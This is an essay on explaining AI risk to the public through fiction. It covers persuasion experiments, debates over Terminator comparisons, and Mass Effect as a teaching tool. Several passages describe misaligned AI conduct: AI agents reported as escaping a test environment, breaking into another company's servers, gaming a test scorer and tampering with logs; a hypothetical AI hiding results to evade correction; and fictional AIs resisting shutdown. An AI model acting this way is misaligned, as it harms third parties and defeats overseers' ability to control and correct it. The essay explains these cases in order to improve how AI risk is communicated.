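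Appel and colleagues suggest that a film could have an indirect effect but no overall one if a clearer idea of a technology also puts some people off, which would cancel out the benefit. Alternatively, they may have had too few participants to detect an overall effect. An experiment with 28 people in each group would have less than a one in five chance of detecting an effect on intentions of the average size that Rahmani and colleagues found. It would need about 175 people in each group for a four in five chance.

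The clear result is also narrower than it sounds. Participants said they could name several chores a robot might do, but nobody asked them to name any. They probably could have, after watching a robot do chores for 89 minutes. But a film can also leave people with a clear idea that is wrong. Someone who has just seen *The Terminator* may feel they know exactly what a dangerous AI would be like, and would then get the top score on a question about how clear their idea is, even if the idea is wrong.

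An experiment with a film about a kind robot also can't show what a film about a hostile one would do. Appel and colleagues expect that stories in which a technology is the dangerous product of human arrogance might make people more negative about it. Their experiment suggests that a film can give people a concept they lacked, even if it doesn't persuade them to like it. That could be useful for explaining alignment, if somebody made a film that got the concept right.

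Appel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Mara and Appel, in which people read either a short story about a robot or an ordinary leaflet about it. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie, and the effect was mediated by how human the robot seemed to them. If stories make machines less strange by making them seem more human, they encourage the anthropomorphism that makes alignment hard to explain. A writer who wants readers to care about an AI character may have to counteract that anthropomorphism.

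### What dystopian fiction does to political attitudes

The most informative experiments on frightening fiction concern politics. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) tested whether dystopian stories change what people think is justified against an unjust government. Their three experiments involved 272 adults recruited online, 408 students from 28 colleges and universities, and 293 students at one university.

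In each experiment, one group read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which young people rebel against a cruel regime, and watched about 18 minutes of scenes from the films. A control group got no media. Everyone rated how far various actions would be justified against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Jones and Paris report these averages for the three experiments combined:

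| Action | No media | *The Hunger Games* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civil disobedience | 74 | 73 |
| Property damage | 28 | 34 |
| Violent protest | 21 | 27 |
| Armed rebellion | 20 | 27 |

The average answer rose seven points along the scale, which does not mean that an extra 7% of people now support armed rebellion. Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average was much closer to "never" than to "always". Still, the change is noticeable for less than an hour of reading and watching, on a question where one might expect people's views to be fairly fixed.

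Jones and Paris then tried to find out which part of the story mattered. In the second experiment, another group watched car crashes and fights from the *Fast and Furious* films. According to the researchers' summary for Good Authority, these clips did not significantly increase support for political violence, so violent images alone don't seem to explain the result. In the third, another group read and watched real news about violent protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, which also had little effect. Jones and Paris conclude that the story changes people's minds through its lesson that ordinary people can and should fight back.

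The third experiment was the weakest. Those who saw *The Hunger Games* rated violent protest and armed rebellion about five points higher than the group that got no media, but neither difference was statistically significant. The gap between the film group and the news group was clearer. But the news differed from the film in more than being true. It also jumped between reports, had no heroine and reached no resolution, so the experiment doesn't show that fiction persuades people more than a well-told true story would. For these questions, Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction and make it easier to reach significance.

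They did check whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted. Only two of more than 900 worked out one of the hypotheses, and about 5% guessed that the study was about the effect of dystopian stories or about political views such as support for violence. The researchers also found no clear sign that the effect depended on whether someone had come across *The Hunger Games* before. This differs from what Young and Carpenter found among science fiction fans, although having come across one series is not the same as a lifelong habit.

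Jones and Paris found no evidence that dark fiction makes audiences cynical and passive, as many people assume. Trust in politicians was 39 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 37 without it, a difference well within chance. This is a reason to be careful about assuming that films about AI must make people despair. If the effect depends on the story's lesson, it matters whether that lesson is that machines will hate us, that companies cut corners, or that one brave person with a gun can solve the problem. But *The Hunger Games* is about human governments, so its seven-point effect is not an estimate of how *The Terminator* changes beliefs about AI.

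### How long the effects last

Most people will hear a talk or watch a film once, and any decision it might influence could come months later. There are good reasons to expect a story's effects to fade quickly. Oschatz and Marker explain that people remember conclusions better when they have worked through the reasons, and an absorbed viewer may not have done so. But people can also keep thinking about a gripping story for days, and they may notice related news. Appel and Richter argued in 2007 that the persuasive effects of fiction increase over time. The effects could also grow if people remember a claim but forget that it came from a film.

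The later evidence gives some support to the idea that effects last, but less to the idea that they grow. Oschatz and Marker found that stories still had an advantage over non-narrative messages at follow-up, but such an advantage can persist even as the effects of both fade. If a story raises people's concern by 10 points and a leaflet raises it by 6, and these effects later fall to 5 points and 1 point, the story is still 4 points ahead, although half of its effect has gone.

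Rahmani and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing stories against either no message or an unrelated one. They found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, and some studies found changes months or even years later. But some of the stories were television series or radio dramas, and a serial that people follow for months has many more chances to influence them than a single film. Appel and colleagues tested a single science fiction film and followed up after two weeks. Participants still had a clearer idea of robots, with their advantage falling only from 1.00 point to 0.97, but they were still not significantly more willing to use one.

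It is harder to show that fiction gets people to act. Braddock and Dillard had only five studies of behavior, and Oschatz and Marker had only seven comparisons. Jones and Paris asked people how likely they were to sign a petition, contact their representative in Congress, volunteer or post about a political issue, all things a campaign on AI risk might ask for. Their average answer was 63 out of 100 after *The Hunger Games* and 60 without it. The difference was not significant, even though the same story had made people more accepting of armed rebellion.

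This may be partly because of what the characters do. Rahmani and colleagues mention the theory that people learn from characters who benefit from their behaviour. A drama about cancer screening can show a woman booking an appointment, and viewers can do the same. In most films about rogue AI, the heroes shoot robots or blow up a computer, so a worried viewer has no sensible example to follow.

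## Deciding whether to compare AI risk to The Terminator

In March 2021 the journalist Matthew Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked his guest Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, whether the danger in it was real. She replied that the risk didn't look much like *Terminator*. She said that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who have those stories in mind find the whole idea ridiculous. Most prominent people explaining AI risk at the time seem to have agreed with her, but the exchange prompted two essays defending the comparison.

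### What the film gets across

The first came from a pseudonymous blogger and also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss risks to humanity. *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) argues that the honest answer to Yglesias was yes, apart from the time travel. The case for worrying about AI is that people may build AI more powerful than they are, and that it may not share their goals. Anyone who remembers Skynet already knows both ideas, so a speaker who starts there can skip a long introduction.

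A speaker who says that AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* still reminds listeners of the film. If he then describes machines that escape human control and kill everyone, they may wonder whether they misunderstood him or whether he is hiding something.

skluug describes a case in which a denial went with a distorted message. Dylan Matthews wrote an article for Vox on why an AI disaster won't look like *The Terminator*. He drew on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described AI systems that seek influence, and took this to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he had meant influence over resources in general, including control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether the misreading had produced the article's theme or the theme had produced the misreading.

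skluug also hopes that fiction can win public support, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. A comet hit Jupiter, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out, and asteroid monitoring gained bipartisan support. But politicians had just seen a real impact as well as two films, and Ord himself was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

Yglesias (2022), in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay for his newsletter Slow Boring, defends comparing AI risk to Skynet but wants people to forget the androids. Most of the screen time shows Arnold Schwarzenegger fighting, so someone who saw the films once, 20 years ago, may take "it's like *The Terminator*" as a warning about armed androids. Yglesias admits that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* treats the problem better, but says that most people will never read it and that he only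 skimmed it himself.

One of his arguments is weak. He notes that AI researchers who don't think the danger is real dislike the films, and takes this as a sign that worried researchers should embrace them. But people can dislike a comparison because it persuades or because it misleads, and we can't tell which from their dislike alone.

### Why Skynet attacks

The most common complaint about the comparison is that Skynet hates people and a real AI wouldn't. skluug checked the films' dialogue and found no hatred in it. In the first film, the resistance fighter Kyle Reese says that the defense computers "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. skluug suggests that critics may be confusing the film with *The Matrix*, in which a machine character gives a passionate speech against humanity.

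skluug is right about the hatred, but calling the plot "instrumental convergence" claims slightly too much. Instrumental convergence requires some other goal, for which staying switched on is a means. The films never say what that goal is. Yglesias fills the gap by supposing that someone instructed Skynet to eliminate threats and that it counted all of humanity as one, which would make it a case of a misspecified goal. Reese mentions no such instruction, though, only that people trusted the computers to run everything. A viewer of the second film could just as easily conclude that Skynet woke up and wanted to live, as an animal would.

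The film shows an AI resisting shutdown, which alignment researchers worry about, but leaves out their reason for expecting it. A communicator who uses Skynet as an example has to explain that it had a job and couldn't do it if people switched it off.

### Whether the film counts as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about AI risk, objects more generally to treating events in an invented story as if they were observations about the world, which he calls generalization from fictional evidence. For example, when somebody proposes building a very intelligent AI, somebody else may object that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as they might mention a real war in another country. They treat the film as a precedent even though they know it is fiction.

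A story also has to commit to one outcome, whereas a forecast can assign probabilities to several. Suppose *The Terminator* depends on five things: an army builds the AI, the army gives it control of nuclear weapons, the army tries too late to switch it off, a nuclear attack follows, and enough people survive to fight a long war against robots. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole story would have about a 3% chance. Someone who asks "Will it be like *The Terminator*?" can therefore correctly answer "probably not" and think they have dealt with AI risk, even though an AI could escape human control in many other ways.

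The film also limits which questions people ask. It shows a war between humans and machines, so the audience wonders who would win. Yudkowsky would rather they ask what kinds of AI people could build and how to make it safe beforehand.

People who defend the comparison can reply that they use the film as an illustration. An illustration can legitimately explain what a claim means, though it doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. One check is to take the film out of the argument and see whether a reason remains. The argument that a system with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off doesn't depend on the film, but "We all saw what happened with Skynet" offers no other support.

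Yglesias sometimes comes close to failing this check himself. In *Terminator 3*, destroying the research behind Skynet only delays it, and he uses this to argue that sabotage and national bans won't work because rival armies will carry on. His actual reason is military competition between the US, Russia and China, which he can defend without the film. But the plot makes his conclusion look more certain than it is, because the screenwriters didn't have to work out whether those countries could have agreed on a treaty.

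### Malice, consciousness and metal bodies

Images of the Terminator have been a problem for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, its Futures director, Emilia Javorsky, recalls that when the institute started talking about AI risk, every article about its work "had a Terminator in it". She thinks people imagine a powerful AI with a "Machiavellian soul", while real systems have no malevolence. The institute now sponsors contests for more hopeful stories.

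Her complaint is stronger against pictures than against the spoken comparison. A speaker who mentions Skynet can then explain that it needs no hatred. A photograph of a metal skeleton with red eyes comes with no such explanation, and many readers will see it without reading the article. The photograph also shows the androids, the part of the film that Yglesias wants people to forget. He replies to the worry about bodies that a computer doesn't need one to launch a missile.

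Consciousness is harder to deal with, because Skynet explicitly becomes self-aware in the second film. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that Americans surveyed were more concerned about sentient AI than about AI in general. Skynet may therefore frighten people for a reason that the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on. If they later decide that a computer can't be conscious, they may stop worrying, even though an unconscious system could still pursue a bad goal.

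### Listeners who know the plot and dismiss the risk

Some people dismiss real concerns because they have heard them before in a film. skluug replies that the plot of *The Terminator* seems silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, so disowning the film won't keep people who worry that an AI might do that from sounding silly. skluug recommends admitting with good humor that the claim sounds crazy, and then sticking to it.

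This seems right for a listener who objects to the central idea. It is less convincing for one who objects to the time travel, because the speaker can drop the time travel without weakening the argument. skluug also calls it dishonest to deny the resemblance just to avoid ridicule. That is too harsh on people like Piper, because whether two things are "alike" depends on which features matter, and she had said which ones she meant.

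Scientists have also used the film to dismiss AI risk. When a new sequel came out in 2019, journalists asked whether it would make people fear AI as *Jaws* had made them fear sharks. The World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* quotes Edward Grefenstette, then a researcher at Facebook, who called it "an unrealistic prospect" that machines would act beyond the control of their creators. He said progress still focused on very specific skills within controlled domains. That was a fair description of much AI research in 2019, but it poorly describes the agents that companies were testing in 2026.

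The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) has a different worry about relying on stories of rogue AI. In *ASI existential risk*, he argues that many people can't believe a machine would escape human control, and so wrongly dismiss the danger as a whole. He thinks the basic problem is the power that a superhuman AI would provide, whoever uses it. In one of his examples, an AI does harm without rebelling, by helping a doomsday cult that asks it to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola.

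Nielsen doesn't deny that rogue AI could happen, and his point doesn't rule out mentioning Skynet, but making the whole case depend on it would be unwise. Some AI experts also consider rogue AI the wrong emphasis. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert said the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it stems from rogue AI instead of slow structural harms to society. Another, answering the same question, was more worried about "evil corporations" than about evil AI. These are selected answers, so they don't show how common such views are.

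### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics also object to any story about extinction, with or without robots. *Big bang, low bar* disputes a *Nature* editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly thought that vivid stories about superintelligence are easy to talk about but may not concern the greatest risk.

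Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines and their opening lines, either all about extinction risk, all about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

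The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they had also distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The changes relative to the control group were:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
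| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 |

After the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, only the first of these changes, an increase, remained significant. The fall of 0.42, which critics would have predicted, narrowly missed significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger. The margin of error there was about 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of 0.42 would be hard to reconcile with that result. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

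Hoes does not seem to have favored the extinction narrative. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes her announcement of the result, which contrasted present threats with "sci-fi doom", as a sign that any bias she had was against that narrative.

However, the participants read news-style headlines and answered questions about them, and a few headlines can't absorb anyone the way two hours of *Terminator 2* can. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a speaker can mention extinction without making an audience care less about deepfakes or job losses, but weaker evidence about the films' effects. They also measured individual opinions, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that this leaves open whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

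Even if comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* does no harm, it probably won't be enough to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. They cite evidence that people become more concerned when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and report a supporting message test with 1,063 people.

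### How the films returned in 2026

On July 22, 2026, OpenAI revealed that one of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a smaller AI company. (An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction.) The Associated Press reported that the date had become known as "Skynet Day". *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (WTOP News, 2026) also compares the break-in to the alien queen in *Aliens* learning to use an elevator and the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* opening a door. These creatures aren't AIs, but they surprise people by working out how to use something built for humans, which is closer to what happened at OpenAI than the nuclear war Skynet starts in *The Terminator*.

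The Irish Times' *OpenAI agent's startling cyberhack* (2026) had a similar tone. Its columnist complained that people had been "swamped" with *Terminator* comparisons for years, then ended by saying that the hack wasn't Schwarzenegger with a shotgun but wouldn't be the last breakout.

The films came up again in September, when current and former employees of AI companies warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone. The Greek newspaper To Pontiki's *AI* (2026) explained the warnings through *Terminator 2*. Much like skluug, it said that Skynet doesn't hate people but concludes that they threaten its existence. The insiders feared that companies might build systems before knowing how to control them, and the article made clear that they weren't claiming anyone had built Skynet.

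In Argentina, Canal 26's *James Cameron, director de Terminator* (2026) presented Cameron's view that the militarization of AI is the greatest danger. The Associated Press dates the same remark to a 2023 interview, though the piece reads like a new warning. Cameron was mainly talking about countries racing to build autonomous weapons, so viewers who wanted an explanation of the Hugging Face attack heard about a different risk.

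A discussion on NPR's *Cineplexity* shows that what people learn about AI risk from films depends on which film they choose and what they take from it. Scott Detrow, who loves the *Terminator* films, said that they had laid it all out: if you give AI too much power, it will seize control and come to kill you. He was partly joking, but this is generalization from fictional evidence. His colleague Geoff Brumfiel preferred HAL 9000 and *Ex Machina*, because their creators mean well and get consequences they didn't intend. He then described something Skynet's story leaves out, which is how an AI can do harm nobody asked for while carrying out a task. Nobody had told the Hugging Face agents to break in, he said, but "they were given a task, and this is how they went about it".

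These examples show that a communicator can't keep *The Terminator* out of the conversation just by not mentioning it, because the audience may have heard the comparison before the talk. But the communicator now also has a real incident to explain, and so needs the film less. The examples don't show what share of the coverage used films.

### The Hugging Face attack and Skynet

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the first independent account of the agents' behavior in August. Two of them work for METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and the third for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, so their account is unlikely to be complete, and some readers criticized the conditions that OpenAI had set for access. Together with the early news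 reports, it allows a comparison with Skynet:

| Feature | Skynet | The agents at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | One network | About 1,200 agents in separate test environments, using a shared message board that nobody had authorized |
| Task | Running US strategic defense | A test called ExploitGym |
| Reason for the attack | Sees people as a threat; they try to switch it off | Trying to trick the program that scored the test |
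| Role of consciousness | Becomes self-aware just before the attack | None needed to explain the attack |
| Means | Nuclear missiles, then robots | Stolen credentials and unknown software flaws |
| Pace | Decides in a microsecond | Finds a way to cheat within four hours, then works on it for days |
| Unity | Acts as one | At least one agent refused to take part |
| Result | Three billion deaths | A break-in at a company |

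In both cases, people gave a system a task and it did something drastic that they had not intended. The agents' reason is more useful for teaching alignment because it is a real example of a misspecified goal. As Greenblatt (2026) summarizes it, the agents worked on getting the scorer to accept cheats and even tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI wanted to know what the agents could do, but the scorer could only check whether they appeared to have done it. The call-center workers who hang up on difficult callers exploit the same kind of gap.

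The attack is a poorer example of resistance to shutdown, because the agents were trying to get a passing score, not to survive. A speaker who says that "Skynet has happened" would misstate their motive.

The film also fitted the first reports better than the later findings. In July, journalists described a single AI breaking out alone, and a month later the investigators described many agents exchanging messages. One of those agents declined to join in and called another's behavior malicious. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, posted on the forum LessWrong, asked for the name of the agent that declined so that people could honor it. Apparently, even readers who follow alignment research closely can find it natural to divide machines into heroes and villains.

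One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot". That is a personal judgment, but it doesn't depend on a comparison to *The Terminator*. The incident may also counter temporal distancing, since it is harder to think of a danger as 150 years away when a small version of it happened in July.

### When to name the film and what to say next

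In most talks and lessons, it is better to wait until a listener mentions the film. That gives the speaker time to explain a misspecified goal with the call center or the ExploitGym agents, examples that won't need correcting later. Waiting is especially important with engineers and officials, who may decide within a minute whether a speaker is serious. If they think his worries came from a film, they may not listen to his reasons.

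Naming the film first makes sense in two situations. One is when people already have it in mind, because the host has just joked about it, the newspaper has printed a picture of the Terminator's skeleton, or most people mentioned it when asked what a bad future would look like. The other is a very short conversation with someone who has never heard of alignment. Yglesias imagines an AI safety researcher at a party who agrees that his work is "basically" about *The Terminator*, rules out the androids with shotguns, and then explains Skynet's mistake. This takes a few seconds, and the other person now knows roughly what he does. Neither Yglesias nor skluug tested the approach on listeners. When researchers asked Americans about "killer robots" instead of autonomous weapons, the more dramatic name hardly changed their opinions. Naming the film may matter less than what the speaker says afterwards.

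When a listener asks, "You mean like *The Terminator*?", a flat yes and a flat no are both bad answers. A better one says which part is relevant and adds the missing reason:

"It's like one part of The Terminator, though not the robots or the time travel. In the film, people try to switch the computer off and it fights back. A real system wouldn't have to be alive or angry to do that, because being switched off would stop it from finishing its job."

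If the listener replies that a computer would just do as it was told, the speaker can describe the agents that were told to pass a test and broke into another company. If the listener still can't imagine a machine getting out of control, it is better to drop Skynet and talk about Nielsen's cult, which requires only an obedient machine. If the listener would rather talk about deepfakes or jobs, the speaker can do so without abandoning the larger risk, since people seem able to worry about both.

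Some listeners will ask what anyone can do about AI risk, and the film doesn't offer a useful answer. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor sets out to destroy the research behind Skynet. Yglesias has his researcher say straight away that blowing up the company wouldn't work. Anyone who brings up the film should say so just as clearly and have a peaceful suggestion ready.

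## Explaining alignment through an existing game: Mass Effect step by step

*Mass Effect* is a trilogy of role-playing games that BioWare completed in 2012. The player controls Commander Shepard, a human officer trying to stop the Reapers, and makes many of Shepard's decisions. The games contain several AIs that behave differently for different reasons, so a speaker can compare them, which is hard to do with Skynet alone. But the plot takes dozens of hours to play, so anyone who hasn't played will need a summary.

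### The parts of the plot that matter

The games call living beings "organics" and thinking machines "synthetics". Players learn the story out of order, but it is easier to explain from the beginning.

Long before humans exist, enormous sea creatures called Leviathans rule the galaxy by controlling other minds. They take tribute from weaker species, but those species keep building machines that destroy their makers. As one Leviathan tells Shepard, "Tribute does not flow from a dead race." So the Leviathans build an AI, the Intelligence, to solve the problem. It sends out an army of servants to collect data on living things, settles on a solution, and attacks the Leviathans without warning. It turns them into the first Reaper, a giant machine that stores what remains of a species. About every 50,000 years after that, the Reapers harvest the most advanced civilizations in the same way and leave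 the younger ones to develop.

About 300 years before the first game, a species called the quarians builds the geth, robot workers that become more intelligent when they pool their processing power. One geth asks whether it has a soul. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, a geth named Legion later explains that geth had asked this before, but this was the first time the question frightened the quarians. The quarians try to shut down every geth. The geth fight back, win the war and drive the surviving quarians into exile. Much later, a minority of geth, whom the others call heretics, join the Reapers.

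The Citadel Council, which governs much of the galaxy, bans AI research. Cerberus, a human terrorist organization, ignores the ban and builds EDI, the AI aboard Shepard's ship. At first she can use only a few of the ship's systems. During an enemy attack, the pilot, Joker, removes her restraints so she can save the ship. She keeps the control he gave her, but according to Gamicus, a games encyclopedia, she is usually content to advise the crew.

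At the end of the third game, the Intelligence appears to Shepard as a child and calls itself the Catalyst. Shepard can destroy the Reapers along with all other synthetics, take control of the Reapers, or merge organic and synthetic life. If Shepard refuses, the harvest continues.

Even fans may not know about the Leviathans, because BioWare told most of their story in an add-on released almost six months after the third game. The two accounts of the Intelligence's orders also differ. In *Mass Effect 3 (Leviathan DLC)*, a fan transcript of the add-on, a Leviathan says the order was to "preserve life at any cost". In *Mass Effect 3*, a transcript of the final conversation, the Intelligence says its makers wanted peace between organics and synthetics. The Leviathan's version is better for teaching because it is short and listeners can see what it leaves out. A speaker should use only one version.

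### Ahmed's case for alignment

In *AI Alignment Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Tawsif Ahmed uses the *Mass Effect* trilogy to argue that alignment is a requirement. He begins with a thought experiment from a talk by Yudkowsky. Someone gives a powerful AI the task of making people smile. At first it does this harmlessly, but then it finds hormones that make people smile whatever they feel, and starts injecting people with them. Its creator finds out and reprograms it, so it hides its results and gets around the new restriction to continue. When the hormones don't work on a few people, it fixes their facial muscles in a permanent smile.

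This is a good explanation of a misspecified goal. The task sounds kind, but it doesn't require people to be happy, so the AI can succeed while they are miserable. Its secrecy also follows from the task, because an AI that let its creator correct it would produce fewer smiles. Ahmed then presents the Intelligence as a similar case, an AI that had to resolve a conflict and did so by exterminating the most advanced species. He concludes that people should develop safety measures before they build such a system, which is reasonable because the AI in his example resists correction once it is running.

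But he also attributes human motives to AI. He says that any sane person would call the AI's behavior "sadistic in nature", although its goal is to produce smiles, not suffering. Elsewhere he imagines an AI that hides from its creator and then decides to pursue him, without giving it any task that doing so would help accomplish. A reader could finish the essay still believing that a dangerous AI has to be cruel.

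Ahmed's explanation of why people would behave better is also misleading. He says that an AI told to bring peace wouldn't hesitate to exterminate a troublesome group, because facts and data would support its decision, while people would also consider history and ethics. But an AI could understand history and ethics and still not act on them, just as call-center staff can know what their manager wants and hang up anyway. He also admits that people have committed genocide, which further weakens the contrast.

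The biggest problem is that he treats the plot as proof that, without proper alignment, AI "will likely exterminate all of humanity". The Intelligence exterminates people because BioWare's writers decided that it would. The games critic Shamus Young (2015), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 21*, quotes Drew Karpyshyn, the first game's lead writer, on an early alternative in which organics' use of "dark energy" was hastening the end of the universe, and the Reapers killed organics to prevent that. If BioWare had kept this idea, Ahmed would have lost his example, but the risk from real AI would be the same. He also leaves out EDI and the geth, whose peaceful behavior would also count if the games were evidence about AI.

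Ahmed says the alignment problem doesn't apply to present-day AI, which he thinks cannot act or modify itself without relying on its creators. That now looks wrong, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have to rewrite themselves to pursue a misspecified goal.

His main argument doesn't depend on *Mass Effect*, because the smile example already gives the reason for concern. The game is still worth using because it can make that reason easier to remember.

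### From a technical claim to a scene

A speaker can avoid most of these mistakes by preparing the comparison in a fixed order:

1. **State the technical claim.** Use one sentence and no names from the game.
2. **Find a scene that illustrates it.** Check the dialogue, because people often misremember a character's motives.
3. **List what corresponds.** Work out who set the goal, what they said, what they wanted and what the system did.
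4. **List what doesn't correspond.** Tell the audience about the difference most likely to mislead them.
5. **Give a real case.** Make sure that it supports the same claim as the scene.

The claim comes first because a memorable scene can suggest almost any lesson. Someone who starts with the geth war could spend ten minutes on slavery and consciousness without getting to alignment. The real case comes last so that the audience doesn't have to rely on the game as evidence. If the speaker can't find a real case, they should tell the audience that the claim rests on argument alone.

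The Intelligence illustrates the claim that a system can carry out an order in a way that defeats the order's purpose. The Leviathans wanted living subjects who would pay tribute, but they asked the Intelligence to preserve life, and it counts a species stored inside a Reaper as preserved. It also knows that its makers "did not approve", so it hasn't simply misunderstood them. The real-world example is the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents were trying to trick the scorer.

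The same procedure gives the following results for four examples from the games:

| Example | Technical claim | What carries over | What misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Intelligence | A system can carry out an order in a way that defeats its purpose | "Preserve life" leaves out freedom, consent and the makers' own survival | The Reapers taunt people like ordinary villains, and the Intelligence finally lets Shepard destroy it |
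| The geth | A system may resist being switched off | The war starts when the quarians try to shut the geth down | The geth ask about souls and seem to fight for their lives, not to finish a task |
| Rewriting the heretics | People can change what a system pursues without persuading it | A tiny change in a calculation leads to different conclusions | The rewrite works immediately, as if alignment were a solved problem |
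| EDI | Limiting a system's access limits the harm it can do, whatever its goals | EDI controls little of the ship until Joker frees her | She turns out to be loyal, so removing safeguards looks wise |

**The Intelligence.** Superjump's *Superintelligence, Black Seas of Infinity, and Mass Effect* compares the Reapers to Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that fills the Earth with paperclip factories because its only goal is to have more paperclips. According to the essay, BioWare spoiled the effect by having a Reaper called Sovereign belittle the player. The comparison is a good way to explain harm without malice, but it leaves out that the Intelligence's whole task is about protecting life, while the paperclip maximizer has no interest in people. The Intelligence is therefore the better example for listeners who think the solution is to give AI a kind goal.

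The Intelligence is a poor example of instrumental convergence, though. It had tried to eradicate the plans for the device that Shepard uses against it, which fits the concept, but it then explains to Shepard how to use the device and says it would accept being replaced. A system that still had a task to finish would have a reason to keep quiet.

After winning their war, the geth leave other species alone for centuries, which one wouldn't expect from a system that keeps gathering resources. The Hugging Face attack isn't a good real example to use here, because those agents weren't trying to survive. A better one would be a test in which researchers tried to switch off a system that still had work to do. The speaker would need to check what the researchers had told the system, because one ordered to keep working would show something different from one that nobody had told to resist.

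**Rewriting the heretics.** The heretics have made a virus that would convert the other geth to their side. Shepard can blow up their station or turn the virus on them. Legion describes how it works: "An equation with a result of 1.33382 returns as 1.33381." Every conclusion that depends on that result then changes too. The Mass Effect Wiki traces the line to the Pentium FDIV bug, a flaw in a 1990s Intel processor that made some divisions come out slightly wrong. Unlike the virus, that bug didn't give any computer a new goal.

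Training an AI model is closer to what happens in the game, because training changes the model's behavior by adjusting numbers inside it. But developers adjust a great many of these numbers and can't reliably predict everything that will change. A listener who has seen Shepard fix an entire faction with one decision may wonder why companies don't do the same.

The mission also raises the question of who decides what counts as a fault. Legion can't settle it, because 573 of its processes vote to rewrite the heretics and 571 vote to destroy them. *Spoiler Warning S4E48* argues that the virus would merely repair the heretics if a Reaper had hacked them, but that if they reached their own conclusions, even war would be better than using it. Shamus Young quotes the web series Extra Credits, which asks players to imagine someone removing a belief they hold dear without their knowledge.

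That thought experiment helps explain why a system might resist correction, since a new goal would be a loss by the standards of its current one. But it also makes correction sound like brainwashing, so some listeners will side with the heretics against anyone who wants to fix a faulty AI. The speaker can return to the AI that wanted smiles and ask whether its creator would have been wrong to reprogram it.

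Shamus Young also wonders why geth with the same hardware and priorities would disagree. The behavior of OpenAI's agents suggests that systems that start out alike may act differently once they have seen different things. Each agent had worked in its own test environment, and at least one refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

**EDI.** Joker frees EDI in an emergency, without knowing what she will do. A speaker can stop the story there and ask whether he made a good decision. People who know the ending tend to say yes, but a good outcome doesn't prove the decision was good. The games also give a reason to doubt it. According to TV Tropes, Cerberus built EDI from the remains of a system on the Moon that had killed staff when they tried to disconnect it. The real case is again the Hugging Face attack. It shows that limits on access help only until an AI gets past them, because OpenAI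 had put its agents in separate test environments and they got out.

The Council's ban on AI failed to stop Cerberus from building EDI only because the writers needed an illegal AI on the ship. Some listeners will cite EDI as evidence that bans on AI don't work, which is the same mistake as using *Terminator 3* to argue against treaties.

### The geth as victims

Many players see the geth war as a story about injustice. The quarians built a race of workers and tried to kill them when they started asking questions. Game Rant notes that the geth later preserved quarian buildings and made memorials, which we would not expect from a race of killers. The blog AmbiGaming Corner (2017) uses the geth to dispute the Intelligence's claim that "the created will always rebel against their creators". On this reading, oppression causes rebellion, and the geth cooperate once they have freedom and respect.

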